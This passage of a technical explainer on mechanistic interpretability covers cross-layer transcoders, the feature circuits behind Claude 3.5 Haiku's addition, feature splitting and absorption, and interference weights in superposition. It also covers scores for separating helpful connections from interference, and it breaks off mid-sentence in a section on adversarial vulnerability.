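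### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often spread one step of computation over several layers. The residual stream tends to grow as later layers add to it, so a model has to keep amplifying a signal to stop newer ones from drowning it out. Transcoders trained one layer at a time represent this amplification as a chain of nearly identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen.

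Their cross-layer transcoder lets a single feature do this work. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate write vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*, the equations are

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*R*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ

where *D*ₖₗ holds the vectors by which features in layer *k* write to layer *l*. JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(*c*‖*d*ᵢ‖*a*ᵢ) for each feature, where ‖*d*ᵢ‖ is the length of all its write vectors joined together. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the earlier one was.

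To find the virtual weight between two features, one adds up the source's write vectors for the layers before the target and takes the dot product with the target's read vector. For a source in layer *k* and a target in layer *l*,

*V* = (*d*ₖ + *d*ₖ₊₁ + … + *d*ₗ₋₁) · *r*

Suppose the source feature is in layer 2 and the target feature is in layer 5. If the source writes (1, 0) to layer 2, (0.5, 0.5) to layer 3 and (0, −1) to layer 4, the sum is (1.5, −0.5). A target that reads along (2, 1) receives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for each unit of the source's strength. The source may also write to layer 5 and later layers, but the target reads the stream before those writes are added. The formula covers only the direct path through the residual stream, not paths through attention heads or other features.

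Ameisen and colleagues trained these dictionaries on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results for the largest were:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Range of dictionary sizes | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Reconstruction error, largest dictionary | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The errors compound when the dictionary replaces every MLP layer at once. For the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test used prompts that the original model completed correctly, but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Barez and colleagues give the same figure of about 50 per cent in their late-2026 survey. So the weights between features in such a dictionary are exact, but they belong to an approximation of the model. Even when the approximation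 gives the same output as the model, it may compute it differently. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other across layers in the single-layer transcoders, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

The extra write vectors make training compute-intensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and that 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. In their measurements, a cross-layer transcoder performed at least as well as separate transcoders trained with the same compute, because it needed fewer features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders.

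### How a model adds two numbers

Addition is the clearest case in which weights between learned features reveal an algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and then considered all 10,000 prompts of this form, with both numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's strength on a grid with one square for each pair of numbers. A diagonal line, for example, means the feature depends on the sum.

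They sorted most of the features into three groups:

1. "Add" features respond to one of the numbers, such as a number that ends in 6 (written "_6") or one near 59.
2. Lookup features respond to a combination, such as one number that ends in 6 and another that ends in 9 ("_6 + _9").
3. Sum features respond to a property of the answer, such as a last digit of 5 or a value of about 92.

To see how the groups connect in general, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. For the 18-layer model, they published the weights among 2,931 features prominent in these problems. That leaves at most 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion in a dictionary of 10 million features. Most of the remaining connections made sense. "Add" features feed lookup features, which feed sum features. For example, features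 for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and similar lookup features.

The lookup features are necessary because no feature can detect a sum in one step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a weighted sum. If the two numbers *m* and *n* contribute separately, that input has the form *p*(*m*) + *q*(*n*) + *c*. It follows that the input for 1 + 4 plus the input for 2 + 3 equals the input for 1 + 3 plus the input for 2 + 4, since both totals are

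*p*(1) + *p*(2) + *q*(3) + *q*(4) + 2*c*

A feature for "the sum is 5" must exceed its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It must then also exceed the threshold on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The same argument rules out a one-step feature for sums that end in 5. If it responds to 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, it must also respond to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9.

Lookup features can satisfy this constraint. A "_6 + _9" feature responds to 36 + 59 and to 46 + 19. Exchanging the second numbers gives 36 + 19 and 46 + 59, which also combine a 6 with a 9. Such a feature works like the AND neuron described earlier, and the sum feature then works like an OR. The sum feature needs positive weights from the lookup features for 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, in either order.

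A separate path estimates the size of the answer. For 36 + 59, features for approximate values combine to activate a feature for a sum of about 92. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so the last digit and a close enough estimate determine the answer, 95. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

The researchers tested this account by reversing the sign of chosen features. Reversing the "_6" features on the 36 + 59 prompt weakened the features for the last digit of the answer but hardly changed those for its size. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit of the correct answer, 95, and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. The fit with this explanation may be partly luck, because reversing "_9" produced 91, and adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. Reversing "_6 + _9" spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

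Arithmetic is an unusually favourable case. The researchers could check every feature on every relevant input, and restricting the set of features removed most of the weights that have no effect in practice. Even so, they misread some features when they looked only at ordinary text. They mistook one "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because a number ending in 5 tended to follow. That label would have placed the feature one step too late in the circuit.

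### Harmful requests and image classes

Weights between features have also been interpretable in a domain less orderly than addition. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team found that the model's "harmful requests" features receive input from earlier features for a variety of specific kinds of harm. The general feature therefore seems to combine many special cases, as the last layer of InceptionV1's dog-head circuit does, and the weights can be used to identify those cases without a test prompt for each. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a label such as "harmful request" may cover features with different functions at different depths. For addition, they could distinguish such functions only because they had complete plots. They found most weights between features hard to understand outside these examples.

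Chen, Li and Peng (2026) apply the same virtual-weight formula to vision transformers in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. For each of 50 image classes, they took the ten earlier features with the largest weights into the class's circuit and replaced each one's activation with its average. Accuracy fell from 60 to 48 per cent in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, from 76 to 67 per cent in DINO, which learns from images without labels, and from 70 to 60 per cent in a conventionally trained classifier.

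Replacing random features gave 66, 73 and 66 per cent. The CLIP figure is higher than the unedited model's, so differences of a few points may be noise. Features with large weights matter more than random ones, but the effect is modest. Accuracy fell further when Chen and colleagues also considered how often two features were active together.

### Labelling features from their weights

Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most. The method WeightLens, from *Circuit Insights*, tries to do without such texts. It works through the layers of a transcoder in order:

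1. It calculates the weight from every vocabulary token to the feature and keeps only extreme outliers, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.
2. It finds earlier features with outlying weights to this one, using a cut-off of 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens from their labels to the list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards any that fail to activate the feature.

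The remaining tokens, with variants such as plurals merged, form the label. An optional step adds the tokens that the feature promotes in the output. Because of the third step, the method does not rely on weights alone, but it needs no text dataset or second language model.

The second step matters for features whose direct weights are misleading. For example, the feature mentioned above has strong weights from "Penh" and "Gaulle" but responds to the word "all". It can take the right label from the earlier feature that drives it, whose own weights point clearly to "All", "all" and "ALL".

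The evaluation used about 250 features per layer, with a language model as the judge. Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. Responsiveness asks the same about existing texts that fit the label. Purity measures whether the feature is active only on such texts. The table compares WeightLens with a standard method based on activating texts, for four layers of Gemma 2 2B:

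| Score (0 to 1) | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, WeightLens | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Clarity, activating texts | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Responsiveness, WeightLens | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness, activating texts | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Purity, WeightLens | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Purity, activating texts | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

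WeightLens labels tend to be clear but incomplete. For example, one feature is active on the token "receptor" and on Python code that draws plots. The weights showed both connections, the second through a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". These words did not activate the first feature on their own, so the third step discarded them and the label mentioned only "receptor". The same step was useful for a feature for plant-dwelling insects, where it discarded a strong connection from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions.

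WeightLens finds a label only if single tokens activate the feature. This was true of 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. The share was lowest in the middle layers of the two newer models, where many features depend on context. Labels based on activating texts also scored worse for the features that WeightLens could not label. A fourth score tested whether changing a feature's strength affects the output as its label predicts. No method averaged more than 0.15 on this test in any layer.

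### Wrong nodes make wrong edges

A dictionary can divide a model's activations into features that are too specific, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Feature splitting divides what might be one edge in the model among many edges in the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features by hand, but this takes time and may lose information. A smaller dictionary would split features less, but it would also capture less of what the model computes.

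In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so the general feature comes to represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Training encourages this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the word "lion" should activate a feature for words that start with L and a feature for lions, each at strength 1, with write directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ at right angles. If the penalty is λ times the total strength, it comes to 2λ. If the lion feature instead writes along (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/√2, it can rebuild the same activations at strength √2 while the "starts with L" feature stays inactive, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ.

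Suppose a later feature reads along *d*₁ because it depends only on the first letter. Its edge from "starts with L" is 1, and its edge from the lion feature is 0.71. On "lion" it receives 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which is correct. Although these weights are exact, someone reading them would wrongly conclude that the later feature responds to lions in particular. They would also expect the edge from "starts with L" to contribute on "lion", but it contributes nothing.

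*Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual way to measure feature splitting and absorption, a 2024 test by Chanin and colleagues based on the first letters of words. A simple classifier picks the feature that best detects a given first letter. If adding more features raises the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by more than 0.03, the letter's feature has split. Absorption is the rate at which the chosen features miss words that start with the letter. On such tests, Paulo and colleagues found transcoders about as prone to absorption as autoencoders, though the results were noisy.

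According to *C²R* (2026), both problems arise because the penalty treats each input separately. In the example, nothing in the loss rewards using the "starts with L" feature on every word that starts with L. The paper adds a term that compares feature choices across a batch of inputs, which reduced splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Other designs arrange features in a hierarchy so that general and specific ones can coexist.

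A more basic doubt is whether all the learned features belong to the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the features of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' own neurons. Many features had nearly the same read and write directions as a single neuron. In late layers, such features typically accounted for around half of all feature activations. They were active in only about a third of the contexts that activated the matching neuron. This fits the paper's finding that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as a transcoder feature's, while its weaker ones are more mixed.

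The remaining features were less stable across training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, around 9,800 features had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000 had a match. If a feature appears in only one run, an edge to it may reflect that run's dictionary more than the model.

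Some of the unmatched features are still useful. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Transcoders also reconstructed the layer's output better. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and corrected their output with one trained linear map, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

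## Large weights that do no useful work

Even with a perfect dictionary of features, some weights between features would be meaningless. When features share dimensions, their directions overlap, which creates virtual weights between unrelated features. Researchers call these interference weights. Some are larger than the weights that do useful work, so a list of a feature's strongest connections can be misleading. Interference weights are a major obstacle to understanding a whole language model from its weights, and the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to explaining one prompt at a time.

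### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues, which stores five features in two dimensions, is a small example. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats networks of this kind as circuits that should pass each feature on unchanged.

The network multiplies a list *x* of five feature strengths by a matrix *W* with two rows, then multiplies the result by *W*ᵀ to get back to five numbers. Finally, it adds a bias and applies ReLU:

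*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The product *W*ᵀ*W* contains 25 virtual weights, one from each input feature to each output feature. To copy its input, the network should have a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else, which is the identity matrix. It can't have these weights. A product that passes through two dimensions has a rank of at most 2, and this identity matrix has a rank of 5. The table shows the weights into the first output feature, with the features numbered around the pentagon:

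| Weights into output 1 | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed, directions of length 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Observed, directions of length 1.2 | 1.45 | 0.45 | −1.17 | −1.17 | 0.45 |

ReLU removes the negative interference, and a negative bias removes the small positive interference. With directions of length 1, however, a bias of −0.31 also reduces the first output from 1 to 0.69 when only feature 1 is active. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the first output is 1 when only feature 1 is active at strength 1, and 0 when any other single feature is active. The correction is imperfect, because feature 1 at strength 0.5 produces an output of only about 0.28.

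ReLU and the bias correct the output on sparse inputs, but they don't remove the interference weights. In this example, they even allow those weights to grow in magnitude, to −1.17. Someone who read the weights without knowing the circuit would conclude that features 3 and 4 strongly inhibit feature 1.

### Weights in superposition

The same problem arises between any two layers that store features in superposition. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah called it weight superposition. The note imagines an ideal weight *w*ᵢⱼ from each feature *i* in one layer to each feature *j* in the next. If the features have directions *d*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, all of length 1, the model has to fit every ideal weight into one small matrix, approximately

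*W* = Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ*d*ᵢᵀ

Applying the edge formula to this matrix gives the observed weight from a source *k* to a target *l*:

*r*ₗ · *Wd*ₖ = Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ (*d*ᵢ · *d*ₖ)(*r*ⱼ · *r*ₗ)

The term with *i* = *k* and *j* = *l* is the intended weight, and the other terms are interference. Each interference term is another pair's ideal weight multiplied by the overlap between the two sources and the overlap between the two targets.

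For example, suppose the ideal weight from "harbour" to "ship" is 2. If "piano" overlaps with "harbour" by 0.6 and "recipe" overlaps with "ship" by 0.5, then the weight from "piano" to "recipe" is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. In a real model the overlaps are usually much smaller, but many of them contribute to each weight.

The formula assumes that ideal weights simply add up in the smaller matrix, an assumption that Olah, Turner and Conerly later doubted. The 2023 note also suggests that interference between weights can sometimes be helpful.

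### The logit weights that raised the suspicion

A study of a small but real language model supported the idea. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They then calculated each feature's logit weights, which are the virtual weights from the feature to every token the model might predict.

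One feature responds to Arabic script, and most of its logit weights form a broad hump around zero. A much smaller group of tokens, made up of Arabic characters and the byte tokens used to spell them, has far larger positive weights. To test whether the hump was full of subtle but useful connections, the researchers compared it with a second model that differed only in its random seed.

The second model had a matching feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Arabic tokens had large weights in both models. The weights in the hump were relatively uncorrelated between the two models, though one would expect a useful connection to appear in both. Bricken and colleagues suggested that all these weights would ideally be zero, but that superposition prevents this.

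Their base64 feature shows why a size threshold won't work. Base64 is a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The weights for the tokens most specific to base64 form a separate group, but those for other tokens blend into the hump. The token "fr", for instance, can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. It makes sense for such tokens to have smaller weights, so useful weights and interference weights overlap in size.

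### Toy models with known answers

Olah, Turner and Conerly built toy models to check whether superposition could produce these patterns, and they describe their results as very preliminary. The first model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 per cent of inputs. As in the pentagon example, the network should copy its input, so only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights should be nonzero.

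The researchers stopped training early because this matched the language model better. The weights formed a hump around zero and a separate group of useful weights. Across two random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights were independent between them. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between the models, while the interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

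In this model, a size threshold would separate the two groups. To reproduce the overlap of the base64 feature, the researchers gave a second model a harder task, *y* = ReLU(*Ax* + *v*). The matrix *A* contains the ideal weights, and every entry of *v* is −0.1. The model must compute this for 128 features using only 16 dimensions. *A* divides the features into eight blocks, with no connections between blocks. Within each block, 10 per cent of the possible weights are nonzero, with values between 0 and 1. Only about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights should therefore be nonzero.

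In this model, as in the language model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped strongly in size. In the toy model, though, they did so only before training had converged. The researchers found no setting that kept all the properties they wanted through full training, so the toy model shows that superposition can produce the overlap, but not that it always does.

### Two definitions of interference

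In a toy model, researchers know which weights should exist. For a real model they need a definition, and Olah, Turner and Conerly offer two:

1. Interference is the difference between an observed weight and the ideal weight, the one the model would have if its features did not have to share dimensions.
2. An interference weight is one whose removal leaves the model's loss unchanged or lowers it. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are.

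Under the first definition, a single weight can be partly useful and partly interference. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3. The second definition classifies each weight as a whole.

The definitions can disagree, as the pentagon with directions of length 1 and no bias shows. The weight from feature 3 to output 1 is −0.81, but its ideal value is 0. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the weight is harmful because it reduces output 1 from 1 to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If features 2 and 3 are active instead, output 1 should be 0. The sum is 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, whereas the output would be 0.31 without the weight. The weight therefore helps by cancelling interference from feature 2, and it does the same for feature 5 when features 3 and 5 are active.

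If these three pairs are equally common, the weight is harmful overall, because removing it would reduce the squared error by 0.65 on the first pair and increase it by about 0.1 on each of the other two. But if features 1 and 3 never appeared together, the weight would only help. It would then count as interference under the first definition but not the second.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a more general way interference can help. When features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that each feature helps reconstruct others in proportion to the variance they share. The overlap then reinforces the signal instead of adding noise. This arrangement also needs smaller weights than one that relies on ReLU to filter out interference, so training that penalises large weights may favour it. A weight created by overlap between two directions may therefore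 be useful.

Neither definition is practical for a large model. The first requires researchers to write out a weight for every pair of features and train the resulting model, and the second requires a separate test for each pair. Olah, Turner and Conerly therefore tried to identify useful weights with scores that are easier to compute, based on a weight's size, its average effect, its average effect on strongly active targets, and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as useful if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

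They considered the results much more promising when they measured how much of the total benefit a score recovered instead of how many useful weights it found. Missing many minor weights may matter less than missing one important weight. This total still treats weights one at a time, but removing several together can have effects that no single removal predicts.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests its rankings on a toy model of this kind by keeping the highest-ranked weights, setting the rest to zero and measuring the loss. Its method, which learns the ranking, separated the weights more cleanly than the alternatives. The reduced model reached a lower loss than the original, which is possible because some of the removed weights were harmful. This result has been shown only for 128 features with known ideal weights.

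### Weighting connections by how often features meet

Ameisen and colleagues found interference on a larger scale in their cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features write to many layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together over millions of tokens. One of the toy models, which Olah, Turner and Conerly gave two sets of 100 features, shows how such weights can arise. Features from different sets never appeared together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative, because training doesn't penalise a connection that never affects the loss.

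Restricting the dictionary to features active in a narrow domain, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition, removes many of these weights. A second approach keeps all the features but multiplies each weight by a measure of how strongly its source and target are active together. If *V*ᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from source *i* to target *j*, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERAᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ × E[*a*ᵢ · 1(*a*ⱼ > 0)]

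Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the two activations, E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, and 1(*a*ⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 when it isn't. ERA is the average amount the source contributes directly through the residual stream while the target is active. It excludes contributions through attention heads.

Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a second version gives more influence to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

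TWERAᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ × E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] ÷ E[*a*ⱼ]

In an invented example, a target feature has no bias and four sources, A to D. Over four tokens, its activations are 2, 0, 3 and 0:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activations on the four tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D | −4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

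The scores correctly drop source B, because D always outweighs it and B never activates the target despite its large weight. They also drop D, although removing D would let B activate the target at strength 3. Both scores handle inhibition poorly because a source that successfully keeps a feature inactive is never active at the same time as that feature, so it isn't counted.

Source C shows a different problem. Its weight is only a tenth of A's, but it gets a high score because it is strongly active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this, where extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. As well as filtering out large interference weights, TWERA changes which connections look important, though it can't turn a weight of exactly zero into a connection.

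The scores still made individual features easier to understand. In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games. When they ranked connections by virtual weight alone, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA instead removed many unrelated connections, and more of the remaining ones made sense. The new list kept the two most interpretable connections from the original, which were to another "say a game name" feature and an "Ultimate frisbee" feature.

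According to *Circuit Insights*, TWERA is a less reliable way to read weights because it depends on a dataset. A different collection of text could produce a different ranking from the same weights, so TWERA loses part of the advantage of reading weights.

### Testing the weights of a small language model

Large weights between unrelated features suggest interference but don't prove it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured what individual weights contribute in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so every path through it is an exact product of matrices. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder with 4,096 features and kept its reconstruction error as a separate term so that the model's outputs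 stay the same.

They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, features and logits. The inputs include 1,024 positions as well as the 4,096 tokens, which makes 5,120 possible sources:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input directly to logits | 21.0 million |
| Input to logits through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input directly to features | 21.0 million |
| Input to features through attention | 83.9 million |
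| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Attention scores between pairs of inputs | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million connections in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The original model represents all of them through a 256-dimensional residual stream, so they can't vary independently.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If *a* is the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit and *p* is the list of probabilities that the model gives the tokens, effectiveness is

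½ E[Varₚ(*a*)]

where Varₚ is the variance weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, which is right because it would not change the predictions. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For a weight *w* into a single logit, it becomes

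½*w*² E[*s*²*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the strength of the source and *p* is the probability of the target token. For example, suppose a source is active at strength 1 on a tenth of tokens. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05. A weight of 5 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.000125, which is 400 times lower. A large weight therefore has little effect if the rest of the model makes its target very unlikely.

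The researchers calculate what a feature's activation would be without a given incoming weight. This assigns a score to sources that keep a feature inactive. In the earlier example, removing source D would raise the target's activation from 0 to 3, so D would get a score, whereas ERA and TWERA give it none.

Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when someone removes the weight. A positive value means that the weight improves the predictions. For a weight that adds *sw* to one logit, the change on a given token is

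log(1 − *p*(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + *sw*, if the target token is the correct one

log(1 − *p*(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)), if it isn't

The logarithm is negative when *sw* is positive. If *sw* is 1 and the token has a probability of 0.01, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.006 when the token is wrong and raises it by about 0.994 when the token is right. The weight therefore reduces the average loss if the token is right more than about 0.6 per cent of the time. If the token is never right, a positive weight to it can only raise the loss.

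Estimating effectiveness takes little enough computation that Turner and colleagues did it for every weight, using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation to estimate for weights that do not lead directly to logits. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so even determining whether a weight helps on average takes a lot of data. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness for their worked examples and for random samples.

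### From "IN" to "utions"

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the predictions, it makes them worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list. The top tokens were then plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

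This strange weight is strong evidence for interference. It connects two tokens rather than features from a learned dictionary, so a badly chosen or mislabelled feature can't explain it. If training could have set each virtual weight separately, nothing in training would have favoured it.

Large weights are often useful. For example, one feature in the same model responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights promote an East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. The strongest negative weights suppress Latin-script tokens such as "European", which also makes sense for Chinese text.

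Sorting weights by effectiveness doesn't cleanly remove interference either. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moves these weights down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones near the top.

A fourth feature shows how the largest weights can suggest the wrong mechanism. It is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in repeated declarations in code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it counts tokens. But the feature also receives information about position through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. The largest remaining input from position is only about 30 per cent of what the feature needs to become active.

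The weights with the highest effectiveness and helpfulness point to a different mechanism. Attention detects that the text is code and excites the feature on newlines and other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens then keep the feature inactive on those tokens. The direct weight from the newline token is small and easy to miss.

### Why the basis matters more than the filter

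Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights made almost no difference. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six groups the best of them had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful weight. This makes sense, because training acts most strongly on the weights that affect predictions most.

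Removing the least effective weights was therefore cheap at first. The table shows the effect on the model's loss in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms:

| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

For comparison, the full model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing every token with equal probability would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. Fifteen per cent of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, far too many for a person to read. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance dropped sharply.

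A better filter might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had a positive average helpfulness. This overstates the problem, since random error alone could make a useless weight look slightly helpful. But even when Turner and colleagues counted only the weights whose 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of per cent were still helpful. Keeping all of them would still leave tens of millions of weights to interpret.

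The requirement could be looser, because most of the helpful weights contribute very little. In the sample, 2.43 per cent of all weights provided 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. In the full model, that would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Keeping 99 per cent of the total helpfulness would require 13.6 per cent of the weights. These estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they may not hold for removing millions at once.

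Turner and colleagues conclude that the larger problem is the choice of basis, meaning the set of units that the weights connect. The same computation can require many connections in one basis and only a few in another. Suppose each of 100 tokens that end words should promote each of 200 tokens that begin them. Connecting the tokens directly takes 100 × 200 = 20,000 weights, while connecting them through an intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" takes 100 + 200 = 300. All 20,000 weights are helpful, so no filter should remove them, but they express one simple rule.

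The current basis also has known faults, since several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic and the four attention heads probably are too. In a better basis, researchers could discard the vast majority of weights without harming the model. Effectiveness and helpfulness could help them recognise such a basis but don't provide a way to find one. Some researchers try to obtain sparser connections by using masks during training, and others decompose the parameters themselves. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has tested whether decomposition separates intended connections from interference when the interference is already known.

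The study covers only one small model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Larger models also have many layers and far more features, so measuring most of their connections this way would take too much computation.

### Can safety research ignore interference?

Interference weights are part of the model people use, even if training would have removed them given more dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly suggest that researchers may still be able to ignore these weights when studying alignment, or that they at least matter much less than the useful weights. They are not fully convinced of this idea and say it needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that if it is false, understanding a whole model from its weights may be impossible.

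One argument for ignoring interference is that training tends to preserve what lowers the loss. If a learned strategy affects a model's behaviour in many situations, the weights that implement it should mostly be helpful. The one-layer study fits this view, because its most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

However, effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over training text. Two features that are never active together in that text could both be active on an input nobody has tried, and a large weight between them would then have an effect. ERA, TWERA and effectiveness would all have ranked that weight near the bottom, because it had no effect on the data used to calculate them.

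An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues proposed that interference could be one cause of these errors. If an output feature has small unwanted weights from many other features, an attacker can change each of those features slightly and produce a large total effect. In their toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. They were reluctant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are other credible explanations.

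Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived what the best attack should look like. Their simplest networks compress evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions, then give each class a score. To raise the score of class *k* relative to class *j*, an attacker should change each input in proportion to

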